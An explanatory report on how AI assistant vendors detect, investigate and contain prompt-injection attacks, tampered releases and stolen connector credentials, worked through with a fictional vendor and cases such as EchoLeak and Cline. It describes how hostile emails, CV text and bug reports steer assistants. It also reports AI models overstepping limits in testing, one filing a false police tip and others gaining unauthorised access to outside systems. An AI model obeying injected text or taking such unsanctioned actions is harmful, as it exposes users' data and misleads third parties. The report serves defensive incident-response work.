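# How Prepared AI Vendors Are for Attacks on Their Assistants, and Whether They Rehearse the Response

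## How an AI assistant can be turned against its users, and who responds

An AI assistant is a product feature that uses a language model to answer requests, read a customer's data and, in some cases, take actions with software tools. Companies sell these assistants as part of email, document and messaging services, and customers connect them to the systems where their staff work. An attacker who gains influence over an assistant also gains its access to data and tools. A weaponised assistant is one that an attacker has caused to act against the people or organisation it serves. The vendor, the company that sells and operates the assistant, then has to detect the attack, stop it, repair the flaw and tell those affected. Vendors can rehearse this work, and customers have good reason to ask whether they do.

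### How an assistant handles a request

A fictional vendor has 2,000 customer organisations and an assistant that reads mail and files and can send messages. An employee at one customer asks the assistant to summarise the week's correspondence with a supplier. The vendor's software builds a prompt, the text the model works from, starting with the vendor's standing instructions and the employee's request. It fetches emails and documents through connectors, which are links to other systems that usually depend on a stored credential, and adds their text to the same prompt. The model then produces either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as sending a message. If the model requests a tool, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating this until the task is complete.

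Some of that text comes from strangers, since anyone can send the employee an email. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when the text is in content the model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it, and the model treats the line as an instruction.

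Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker typed commands into a form field. Developers can close it with parameterised queries, which make the database treat the input as data. A language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Developers can put markers around an email or label it as untrusted. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

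*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) helps to explain why. The researchers trained classifiers to estimate, from a model's internal states, which source the model attributes a passage to, and found that style mattered more than labels. In one test, they labelled a whole conversation as the user's words, but the classifiers still gave passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of registering as reasoning and a 2% probability of registering as user text. Across 1,000 simulated attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers found the least confusion about the source to 70% where they found the most.

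Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved that no defence working only inside such a model can guarantee perfect prevention. Part of the proof concerns an ideal observer who must guess, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both are equally likely, the observer's lowest possible error rate is

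P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of representation are statistically identical and 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the observer still errs one time in twenty. Overlap is certain at the model's input, where the word "send" has the same representation whoever wrote it. For the deeper layers Pant and colleagues assume overlap instead of deriving it, though the findings of Ye and colleagues suggest that the assumption is realistic.

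The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not give the rate at which attacks succeed or cover controls outside the model, such as a separate program that decides whether a message may be sent. David C recommends focusing on such controls. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that an outsider might always be able to trick, and advises developers to limit what it can do. However, an assistant that cannot send messages is less useful, so most vendors will accept some risk and will need a plan for when an attack succeeds.

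### Three routes, and two neighbouring problems

Hostile content is the attack route specific to AI. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the vendor's code or get the user to do anything unusual, and the assistant acts with permissions it legitimately holds. EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, let anyone who could send an email attack this way.

An attacker can also tamper with a release by altering the product or an update, which customers then receive through the normal channel. This happened with the coding assistant Cline in 2026. If a vendor runs one version of a hosted assistant for everybody, a tampered release can reach all of its customers at once.

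An attacker can also steal the credentials behind the connectors and use them to read mail or files directly, without involving the model. The connected system then receives requests that appear to come from the assistant. Changing the model or its instructions does not stop this. Both tampered releases and stolen credentials are familiar to security teams. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes close equivalents among its general examples of incidents.

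Attackers can also combine these routes. Hostile content might cause an assistant to reveal a credential, which the attacker could keep using after the vendor removes the content.

Two other problems are often grouped with attacks that turn an assistant against its user. A criminal may use a model against outsiders, for instance to write phishing emails, or a model may cause harm with no attacker involved. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, puts all of these in one list of incident types, with entries for indirect prompt injection, phishing content and "rogue" agents that take unexpected actions. Its example of a rogue agent is an assistant that closes a curtain when the user says "thanks". To that user, a malfunction and a planted instruction would look the same, so responders may have to start work before they know whether there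 is an attacker.

### Who controls what

A hosted assistant involves up to three parties: the customer, the vendor, and the model provider, which supplies the underlying model. The vendor and the model provider may be the same company. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) proposes making exactly one party accountable for each component and works through a case in which prompt injection makes a customer-service chatbot expose personal data.

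In that case, the model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting its known weaknesses. The application developer, which for a hosted assistant is the vendor, is responsible for input checks and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The platform provider, often the vendor again or a cloud company it hires, is responsible for isolating customers from one another. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot may access and maintaining its own response procedures. CoSAI warns that without this division, each party blames the next while the incident continues.

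CoSAI's earlier incident framework divides responsibility less helpfully, because it assigns incident detection to "consumers", a group that includes both application developers and the organisations that use their products. For a hosted assistant, that puts the vendor and its customer in the same group, although they can see and change very different things. Nelson and colleagues leave the division of responsibility to the contract, which should also settle whether a provider may act at once on the customer's behalf, for example by deactivating a service.

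Customers usually cannot patch a hosted assistant, because the vendor controls the program, its standing instructions, its filters and the choice of model version. According to Oracle's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI*, the vendor of software sold as a service is responsible for everything up to and including the application, and the AI inside is effectively a black box. A customer can typically limit the damage by restricting who uses the assistant, disconnecting data sources, tightening file permissions or no longer using the product, but these steps do not fix the flaw.

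Customers also see only part of what happened. According to Microsoft's documentation, the customer's audit log for Microsoft 365 Copilot records the user, the time, the application, and the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed. A yes-or-no field shows whether Microsoft detected an injection attempt in a given resource. Prompts and responses appear only as ID numbers. CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026) also warns administrators that a log entry proves a conversation took place but doesn't include its wording. Microsoft keeps these records for 180 days by default. When it released a playbook for investigators in June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described its AI telemetry as "metadata-first".

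A customer can learn from such a log that Copilot opened a particular email, but not how the email changed the answer. If the vendor's detector missed the attack, the field for that email contains no warning. Nelson and colleagues note that a service provider may spot malicious activity sooner than a single customer because it can correlate events across customers. If one hostile email reached fifty of the fictional vendor's customers, each might find a single odd record, while the vendor could find all fifty.

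### The response cycle

The NIST guide SP 800-61 revision 3 defines an incident as an event that harms or imminently threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or that breaches security policy or law. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit, and it may exist for years without leading to an incident.

The previous edition, from 2012, set out a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues explain that incidents were relatively rare then and that teams usually resolved them in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the 2025 edition spreads the work over six continuous functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Lessons feed back into all six as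 soon as they emerge.

At the fictional vendor, Detect would begin with an alert or a customer's complaint and end when staff decide that the facts meet the company's criteria for an incident. Under Respond, staff would estimate how far the attack had spread, contain it, remove its cause and notify those affected. Under Recover, they would restore the service, check that it works and write an after-action report recording what happened, what the team did and what it learned.

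The 2025 edition no longer gives detailed procedures, because they change too often and differ too much between technologies. CoSAI's incident framework provides some for AI systems.

| NIST function | General purpose | Examples of CoSAI's adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set strategy and policy | Decide who may put new model weights into production |
| Identify | Understand current risks | Keep inventories of datasets, models, prompts and dependencies |
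| Protect | Apply safeguards | Limit privileges; filter inputs and outputs |
| Detect | Find and analyse possible attacks | Monitor the AI system and collect its telemetry |
| Respond | Act on an incident | Switch to a safe snapshot, throttle interfaces, revoke leaked keys, inform users |
| Recover | Restore operations | Rebuild or retrain from trusted baselines and test before full release |

Only whoever controls the model can take some of these steps. If the fictional vendor licenses its model from another company, it cannot retrain the model, and it can return to an earlier version only if the provider still offers one. The vendor can revoke keys and disable its own features without anyone's permission. The framework's detailed workflow still follows the four older phases.

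The framework is voluntary guidance. CoSAI's governing board approved version 1.0 in October 2025, and OASIS Open, the standards consortium that hosts CoSAI, announced it the following month in *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks* (2025). CoSAI has more than 40 industry partners, and its main sponsors include Google, IBM and Microsoft, which sell AI assistants. CoSAI still listed the framework among its current work in July 2026.

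### Where ordinary response falls short

According to *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), AI systems undermine three assumptions of ordinary incident response: that behaviour is repeatable, that a patch can remove the flaw, and that evidence lies in familiar places such as system logs and disk images.

Responders normally reproduce an attack to understand it, then run it again to confirm that the repair worked, but the same hostile text may succeed against a model in one session and fail in the next. In its guidance on AI incidents, Microsoft therefore warns that a single test pass cannot verify a fix. If an attack works one time in twenty and each attempt is independent, an unrepaired assistant will pass a single test 95% of the time and fourteen in a row almost half the time.

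There is also often no definitive patch. Microsoft points out that the cause may be the interaction of training data, retrieved content and user context, rather than a single line of code that can be corrected. Vendors can tighten instructions, filters and permissions or change the model, but each change may alter behaviour elsewhere in the product.

A successful injection can look like an ordinary, successful request in network monitoring tools. Investigators therefore need the prompts, outputs, tool calls and retrieval queries, along with the identity behind each one, but privacy settings may have prevented the vendor from keeping these records. Meghnagi and colleagues add that investigators should determine the compromised session's reach, meaning everything it could have read, changed or sent, as well as what the attacker did.

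These difficulties are greatest when the attack arrives as hostile content. A vendor can withdraw a tampered release or revoke a stolen credential, and both may leave traces that ordinary investigators know how to interpret. Much of traditional incident response still applies. Microsoft still advises responders to put one person clearly in charge and to stop the harm before they finish investigating it.

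Vendors can practise all of this in three main ways. In a tabletop exercise, the people responsible hold a guided discussion to decide how they would handle a simulated incident. In a technical drill, staff are timed as they use the real controls, for example to revoke credentials or disable a feature. A red-team exercise is an authorised simulated attack, and it tests the response only if the defenders have to detect and handle it. The fictional vendor could use a tabletop exercise to settle who has the authority to switch off message-sending for all 2,000 customers, but it would need a drill to find out how long that takes.

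## Detecting an attack and finding which customers were affected

The fictional vendor may first hear of an attack from a researcher, a customer, an automated alert or its model provider. Staff then have to work out whether there has been an incident, how serious it is and which of the 2,000 customers it affects.

### Where the first signal comes from

Researchers usually send the vendor the best technical account of a flaw and can show how to trigger it, but they seldom know whether anyone has used it against a customer. A customer may have found a message that nobody remembers sending but have no idea what caused it. A model provider might notice similar hostile text arriving through several vendors at once, but it often cannot tell which of a vendor's customers sent a given request.

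Automated alerts are faster, but someone has to guess in advance what an attack will look like. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, gives sample rules in its *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025). One quarantines the access key and alerts the on-call engineer when a single network address causes more than 50 failed content checks in ten minutes. This would catch someone trying many versions of an attack, but it would miss a malicious email that works the first time, because the request comes from an ordinary employee at an ordinary address. Another rule blocks any answer containing text that looks like a credential, however the attacker got in. It wouldn't protect a confidential contract, which has no recognisable format.

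The guide puts organisations that learn of incidents from user complaints at the lowest of its four levels of detection maturity. Complaints are an even weaker safeguard when the assistant's action affects an outsider, as a case from 2026 shows.

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. No attacker was involved. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to make up example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages, and it filled in the form as though it might have information about the case. Anthropic discovered the false tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), called the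 two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

The police had the tip in their records all along, but the site had flagged it as spam, and only Anthropic could have connected it with an AI company. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action and rates the real-world impact of all the cases as minimal. The company has since turned off internet access for Claude during internal testing until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

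The case is limited evidence about attacks on a product. It was an internal test, which a company may watch less closely than its customers' sessions, and there was no customer to complain. On the other hand, nobody was trying to hide the submission, whereas an attacker probably would. The case shows that a leading AI developer can hold the relevant records for more than two months without noticing what they contain.

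### Intake under load

Far more software flaws were reported in 2026 than in 2025. The usual measure is the number of CVEs, which are numbered entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the year's total passed 100,000 in November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives two slightly different counts, 100,222 by 13 November from the security firm VulnCheck and 97,664 by the following morning from the tracking site CVE.ICU. CVE.ICU had counted 48,150 in all of 2025, so its daily average rose from 132 to 308. VulnCheck attributes most of the volume to people using AI to search for flaws.

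VulnCheck estimates that attackers use only about 1.4% of these flaws. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports, using figures from Cisco's research unit Talos, that published vulnerabilities rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited rose 37%. Microsoft's October release contained 1,415 advisories, compared with an average of about 100 a month before June. Attackers had already exploited one of them.

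An intake team therefore has to find a few urgent reports among many that can wait. CVE counts measure its work only indirectly, because they leave out duplicates and mistaken reports, which also take time to read, and flaws in hosted assistants may never receive a CVE number. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has finished checking old code, but a vendor that staffed its intake team for 2025's volume of reports has a backlog until then.

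Someone who reports a flaw first needs an acknowledgement. Reports to the makers of the coding assistant Cline went unanswered before its 2026 compromise. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) documents a quicker response from Microsoft. Datadog reported a flaw on 2 September 2025, and Microsoft acknowledged it the next day, reproduced it on day 13, rated its severity on day 21 and had repaired it by day 33.

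Three weeks may be a reasonable time to rate a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited, but logs expire in the meantime. If a vendor keeps logs for 30 days and preserves them 21 days after a report, it will have records from only the nine days before the report. Preserving them on the day it acknowledges the report would save all 30. The vendor should therefore copy the relevant logs before deciding how serious the report is, even though most of the copies will turn out to be unnecessary.

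### Deciding that a report is an incident

There is no widely accepted definition of an AI incident, according to OWASP's guide, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) quotes. For attacks on an assistant, the NIST definition is usually enough. If logs show that hostile text made an assistant disclose a customer's data, the vendor has an incident. It may also have one before any harm occurs, for instance if instructions for the attack are circulating and customers have begun to receive suspicious messages.

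A serious flaw is harder to handle when there are no usable logs. If the flaw was easy to exploit and customers were exposed to it, treating the missing evidence as a reason to escalate would be better than saying there is no evidence of an incident. Otherwise, a vendor with poor records would declare fewer incidents than one with good records.

Someone must also have the authority to declare an incident. In CoSAI's sample division of roles, the incident commander is accountable for that decision and an AI engineer does the work behind it, while the legal and communications teams are only informed. A vendor may want its lawyers involved sooner, because legal deadlines can depend on when the company became aware of a breach.

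Under OWASP's guide, staff rate an incident's severity by scoring five kinds of impact from 1 to 4. These include the effects on the system's function and on data. The highest score becomes the severity of the whole incident.

Suppose a hostile email has made the fictional vendor's assistant send out confidential files. The assistant still works normally, so functional impact scores 1. Data impact scores 4, and the other three kinds score 1, 3 and 3. The two ways of combining the scores give

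highest score = max(1, 4, 1, 3, 3) = 4

mean score = (1 + 4 + 1 + 3 + 3) / 5 = 2.4

A score of 4 makes the incident critical. Under the guide's example targets, the vendor would then have less than 15 minutes to begin containment, four hours to remove the cause and eight hours to restore the service. Averaging the scores would give 2.4, which rounds to 2, two levels lower, mostly because the assistant kept working while it leaked the files.

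The rule stops a minor effect in one area from offsetting a disaster in another. It is also quick, since staff can stop scoring and start responding as soon as they reach a 4. But it discards most of the information in the scores. An incident that scores 4 on everything gets the same rating as this one, so a vendor with two critical incidents at once would need another way to choose between them, such as comparing the full sets of scores.

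It also makes high ratings common. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of five scores from 1 to 4, 781 (76%) contain at least one 4, which is enough to make an incident critical. Real incidents are not spread evenly over these combinations, but a single overcautious 4 would still produce a critical rating. Intake teams are already overloaded, and too many critical ratings would make the label less useful to them.

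Assistants make it harder to rate an attack's severity. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises organisations to consider what the model could access as well as what it did. That is sensible in the first hour, when nobody knows what the attacker took. But an assistant that can read all of an employee's mail and files would then score high on data impact after almost any successful injection, and according to OWASP's guide, not every successful injection needs escalation. One solution is to base a provisional rating on what the session could access, then lower it if the logs justify that.

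### What the records can prove

Investigators need records of what happened inside each session to confirm or lower that rating. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends logging the model version and the output, and keeping enough context to reconstruct events. For an assistant that reads mail and uses tools, seven kinds of record matter most.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
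| Prompt | The full text the model received, including any hostile passage | Whether the model followed that passage |
| Output | What the model answered, and whether the answer contained private data | Whether anyone read the answer or acted on it |
| Retrieved documents | Which emails and files entered the prompt | Whether they changed the model's behaviour |
| Tool calls | Which actions the model requested, with what details and what result | Whether the user or an attacker caused the request |
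| Identity | Whose permissions the session used, and therefore what it could reach | Whether that person knew what was happening |
| Model version | Which model produced the behaviour | Whether a different version would have resisted |
| Session identifier | Which of the other records belong together | What happened in the session |

The records are most convincing when combined. Suppose a session log shows that the assistant retrieved a hostile email and then sent a file to a web address. If the address appears in that email and nowhere else in the prompt, the email almost certainly caused the request. Without the email's text, investigators would know only that one event followed the other.

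A missing record can also be a sign of an attack. If the customer's mail system shows requests made with the assistant's credential but the vendor has no matching sessions, someone may have stolen the credential. The reliability of this inference depends on how complete and accurate the vendor's logs are.

Investigators rerun attacks in an isolated copy of the system to understand a flaw, but this is a poor way to establish what happened to a particular customer. Besides the model's inconsistency, the user's mailbox, files and permissions will have changed since the attack, and the vendor may have changed the model too. Security Affairs' *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* describes tests in which Anthropic put models through replicas of earlier incidents. The rate of severely harmful actions fell from 82% to between 31% and 33% with newer models.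 An investigator who reran an attack on an updated assistant could easily see it fail and wrongly conclude that it had never worked.

Hosted products can change while the vendor is still examining a report. In July 2025 Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. When he tried to collect more evidence six days later, Copilot's behaviour had already changed, although Microsoft still listed the case as one it was trying to reproduce.

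Rerunning an attack on the live system can also cause new harm, for instance by sending more data to the attacker or revealing that the vendor is investigating. A successful rerun would prove only that the attack can work. If the attack succeeded in a quarter of laboratory runs and twelve customers had been exposed once each, the vendor could expect about three victims but could not identify them.

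### When the logs are incomplete

All of this assumes that the logs are accurate, but the flaw Korman reported was in the audit log itself. He explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that Copilot could summarise a file for a user without recording that it had opened the file. Korman found the flaw by accident while testing a product that relied on the log, but a dishonest employee could have triggered it deliberately with a simple request. According to Heise's *AI assistant*, companies need complete audit logs to detect documents leaking to unauthorised people.

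Microsoft released a full fix on 17 August 2025 and rated the flaw "important". It did not assign a CVE or notify customers. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the problem at a conference in August 2024, before Korman's report, according to Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion*.

Microsoft told Korman that it assigns CVEs when customers have to do something to stay protected, and that this fix would reach them automatically. That would take care of future log entries, but a customer investigating an earlier leak still needed to know that its log might be incomplete. Otherwise it could have cleared an employee or an assistant because the log was missing a file access. How often file accesses went unlogged by chance is unknown. Korman believed that most organisations with Copilot licences had inaccurate logs, but he based this on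 how easily he had run into the problem, not on a survey.

In September 2025, Datadog reported another logging gap, this time in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom assistants. Microsoft's documentation listed certain administrative changes as logged by default, but four kinds of change left no record. These included changes to an assistant's authentication and conversation logging, so someone with editing rights could have opened an assistant to outsiders and stopped recording their questions without either change being logged.

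All four kinds of change appeared in the log when Datadog retested in October. By November two of them were missing again, and in March 2026 they were still appearing inconsistently. Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. Datadog sells log-monitoring software, so it has an interest in such findings, but it published its test procedure and a detailed timeline. Any vendor could use its method, which is to carry out a known set of actions, wait a day for the entries to arrive and compare the log with the list of actions. Because the gap came back after the repair, vendors should repeat the test regularly and after each major update.

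Other gaps in the logs are deliberate, because prompts and answers can contain medical details, legal advice and complaints about a manager. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* warns that putting them in a general audit log, where administrators could read them, would be a major violation of privacy. It would also give an attacker who took over one administrator's account a large store of company secrets. Splunk sells software for analysing logs, so it has little commercial reason to argue for collecting less.

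The longer a vendor keeps such text, the more there is to steal. The sooner it deletes the text, the less it can say about an attack that it discovers late. If an attack began T days before the vendor preserved its logs, and the logs last L days, then

missing period = T − L

whenever T is greater than L. With 30-day logs, an event that went unnoticed for 72 days, like the Philadelphia tip, would have left no trace for the last 42 of them.

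A vendor can ease the conflict by keeping some records longer than others. It could keep identities, session identifiers, document names and tool calls for a year, but delete the text of prompts and answers after a month unless investigators need it. It could also encrypt the text and require two people to approve access. If it kept a hash of each retrieved document, a short code calculated from the content, it could still search for a known hostile email after deleting the text. An ordinary hash finds only exact copies, so an attacker could defeat the search by changing one word in each message. Each of these measures gives up some evidence, and the vendor should decide before an attack how much it will give up, preferably with its customers.

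### From one message to a list of customers

Once the vendor knows what to look for, it has to search every place where the attack could have left a trace. Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how a search can miss some of them. In several cybersecurity tests, its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for the evaluation organisation METR, it found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed.

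Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed, which covered about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude then reviewed those transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

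A vendor could use the same two-stage method for a hostile email, starting with a search of everything that takes little compute and then closely reading whatever it finds. Finding the four known incidents again was a useful but weak check, because a search that detected only 70% of incidents would still have about a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of finding all four. A vendor can test its search more thoroughly by planting many harmless examples in the logs and counting how many the search finds.

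The fictional vendor's search begins when a customer reports that the assistant sent a message to an unknown address. The vendor preserves its logs the same day and traces the behaviour to a hostile email. The customer's copy of that email is dated 45 days earlier, and the vendor takes that date as the start of the attack. The logs go back only 30 days. They show that 140 of the 2,000 customers received the email and that the assistant retrieved it at 12 of those. They also record a suspicious outbound request at 3 of the 12.

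The vendor should treat the three as victims unless it finds an innocent explanation. The request shows only an attempt to send something. Investigators need the details of the tool call to learn what was sent, and the response from the receiving end to learn whether it arrived. They should also list everything else the session could have read or changed, since the attacker may have used the assistant for more than one purpose.

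At nine other customers, the assistant read the hostile email but made no outbound request that looked suspicious. The attack may have failed there, or it may have succeeded in a way that this search does not detect, for example by altering an answer, editing a file or sending data through a channel that looked normal. Investigators should read the outputs and tool calls from those sessions before deciding that any of these customers was unaffected. If an assistant copied the hostile text into a shared document, they must also search for that document, because other people's assistants may have read it.

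Another 128 customers received the email, but the logs don't show any assistant retrieving it. If the retrieval log is complete, no assistant at those customers read the email in the past 30 days. The email could still be in their mailboxes, where an assistant might retrieve it later, so helping these customers is more urgent than investigating them. There is no record that the remaining 1,860 customers received it.

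None of this covers the first 15 days of the attack. That gap applies to all 2,000 customers, including the 1,860, so the counts of 140 recipients, 12 retrievals and three suspicious requests are minimums. If the attack had run at a constant rate and reached different customers each day, those 15 days would have added about 70 recipients, six retrievals and one or two suspicious requests. But attackers have no reason to keep to a constant rate, and the vendor cannot use an estimate to identify which customers to contact.

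Other records may fill part of the gap. Emails keep their delivery dates after the vendor's logs expire, so customers can search their mailboxes for copies of the attacker's email from the first 15 days. Any customer who finds one belongs on the list of those whose assistant may have read it. Finding none is weaker evidence than finding one, because a user, or the assistant acting for the attacker, could have deleted the email. The connected mail and file systems may have longer logs of what the assistant opened, and a customer's own audit log may go back further than the vendor's.

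The vendor will probably never be able to tell most of the 1,860 that they were unaffected. It can tell them that it found no sign of the email in the past 30 days and has no logs for the 15 days before that. It can also tell them which of their own records they could check.

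## Stopping the attack by disabling features and revoking access

The fictional vendor cannot wait for a complete list of victims, because assistants could still retrieve the hostile email. The vendor must first contain the attack, which means stopping further harm before fixing the cause.

### Seven ways to contain an attack

The vendor's main options run roughly from the narrowest to the broadest.

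| Step | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost to customers | Evidence at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block known content | Further copies of the hostile email reaching the model | Reworded copies | Small, unless the filter also catches legitimate mail | The email itself, if staff delete it instead of quarantining it |
| Disable one tool or outbound channel | Actions that depend on it, such as sending messages | False answers, edited files and other ways to send data out | Users do that task by hand | Requests waiting in the tool's queue |
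| Cut a connector | The assistant's access to one system | Direct use of a stolen credential | The assistant can't answer questions about that system | The assistant's index of that system, if staff delete it |
| Revoke credentials | New access with stolen credentials | Sessions that are already open, and any credential the vendor missed | Administrators have to reconnect | Details of which credentials existed and when each was last active |
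| Clear stored memory | Hostile instructions saved from earlier sessions | The email or document they came from | Users lose saved preferences and history | The planted instruction and the date it arrived |
| Roll back the model or release | Flaws and tampering that came with the newer version | Flaws that the older version shares | Users lose recent features and perhaps recent security fixes | The settings and files of the version that was running |
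| Suspend the assistant | Everything the assistant does | Stolen credentials that work without it | Users lose the whole service | Live sessions that exist only in temporary memory |

Blocking the malicious email is the obvious first step. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man recommends blocking the source of hostile content so that the assistant cannot retrieve it again. This might take minutes, but the attacker can reword the email just as quickly, and EchoLeak got past several of Microsoft's defenses against such attacks.

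The vendor should also disable message-sending for all 2,000 customers, because the harm it suspects so far comes from outgoing messages. Employees could still ask for summaries. The Isle of Man guidance includes a milder version, in which the assistant keeps its read-only tools or a person approves each high-impact action. Approval keeps more of the product working, but it only helps if the user notices something wrong with the message.

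How narrowly anyone can disable features or revoke access depends on how the vendor built the product. Asana, which sells project-management software, has a connector for AI applications. According to Asana's developer documentation, every authorisation gives access to all the connector's tools, so a customer can't use the authorisation to let an assistant read tasks but not change them. The assistant's actions also appear under the name of the user who authorised it, which makes them harder to tell apart from the user's own.

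A broader step does not always replace a narrower one. Suspending the whole assistant, for example, does not stop someone from using a stolen connector credential, so the vendor also needs to revoke the credential. CoSAI's incident framework recommends resetting an assistant's memory if an attacker may have planted something in it. If the vendor does this before blocking the email that carried the instruction, the assistant may read the email again and save the same instruction. Rolling back to an earlier version works best against a tampered release or a bad update, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. It is less useful against prompt injection because the older version is probably vulnerable too.

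CoSAI tells responders to make forensic copies before containment, while under the Isle of Man guidance, stopping ongoing harm comes first and containment should be reversible. The vendor can mostly follow both. Disabling message-sending destroys almost no evidence, so staff can do it immediately, then copy the assistant's memory and session records before clearing anything. The advice is harder to follow when revoking credentials, because revocation can't be undone and each affected customer has to reconnect. But delay is most dangerous when someone has stolen a credential. Saving a list of the credentials and their last uses before revoking them should take only a few minutes.

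### Who can order a shutdown

In CoSAI's sample division of roles, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline and an AI engineer carries it out. They consult the legal team and inform the communications team. Consulting lawyers is reasonable during office hours, but waiting for one to respond at night or on a weekend could prolong an attack. To prevent repeat incidents, CoSAI also advises organisations to clarify who may disable or roll back a system, but it would be better to do this before the first incident.

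The engineer on call has a personal reason to hesitate. If they disable message-sending and the alert turns out to be false, 2,000 customers will notice and a manager will want an explanation. If they wait and the attack turns out to be real, they can say that they followed the usual procedure. The company can correct this by agreeing on a threshold in advance. Suppose an hour of continued attack would do harm H and an hour without the feature would cost C. Disabling the feature is then worthwhile on average if the probability of a real attack, p, satisfies

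p > C / H

If H is 20 times C, the threshold is 5%. Few engineers would disable a feature for every customer on a 5% suspicion without written instructions from their employer. The estimates will be rough, and C should include the trust the vendor loses with each false alarm.

One workable rule would let the engineer on call disable any single tool or connector for up to four hours without asking anyone. The incident commander would have to approve a longer outage or the suspension of the whole assistant. A commander or deputy should be on duty at all times and needs a way to reach the controls if attackers have compromised the company's usual sign-in system. A vendor that licenses its model from another company also needs a contact there who answers at night.

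### How long containment takes

Containment time has three parts:

containment time = decision + execution + propagation

Decision time is how long it takes to reach someone with authority and get an answer. Execution time is how long staff need to operate the control. Propagation time is how long it takes for the change to apply everywhere. A connected system may check a credential once and then accept requests for the next hour, so a thief with an open session can keep making requests after the vendor has revoked the credential.

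Suppose the fictional vendor needs 40 minutes to reach the decision-maker and 10 minutes to revoke the credentials, and cached sessions keep working for up to 60 minutes after that. Containment then takes up to 110 minutes, and about 55% of that is spent waiting for the cached sessions to expire.

| Change | Decision | Execution | Propagation | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10 | 60 | 110 |
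| Automate the revocation | 40 | 1 | 60 | 101 |
| Let the engineer on call decide | 5 | 10 | 60 | 75 |
| Limit sessions to 15 minutes | 40 | 10 | 15 | 65 |
| Let the engineer decide and limit sessions | 5 | 10 | 15 | 30 |

Shorter sessions would save five times as much time as better revocation software, which would save only nine minutes. However, the connected systems would have to check credentials more often, and an outage of the service that checks them would affect users sooner. After attackers stole tokens from the chatbot Salesloft Drift in 2025, Larsen, Lin and colleagues recommended session timeouts to limit how long a compromised session lasts (*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, 2025).

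Which step takes longest depends on the control. If the vendor disables message-sending in its own software, which checks every request, the change takes effect almost immediately. Containment then takes 50 minutes, including 40 to reach the decision-maker.

### Cline: a quick fix and a missed token

The 2026 compromise of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, involved all three routes of attack. Hostile text could lead to stolen credentials, and someone used a stolen credential to publish a tampered release.

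On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an AI agent to sort the bug reports in their public code repository. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run commands, so an attacker could use a report to take control of the agent and then reach the credentials Cline used to publish its software.

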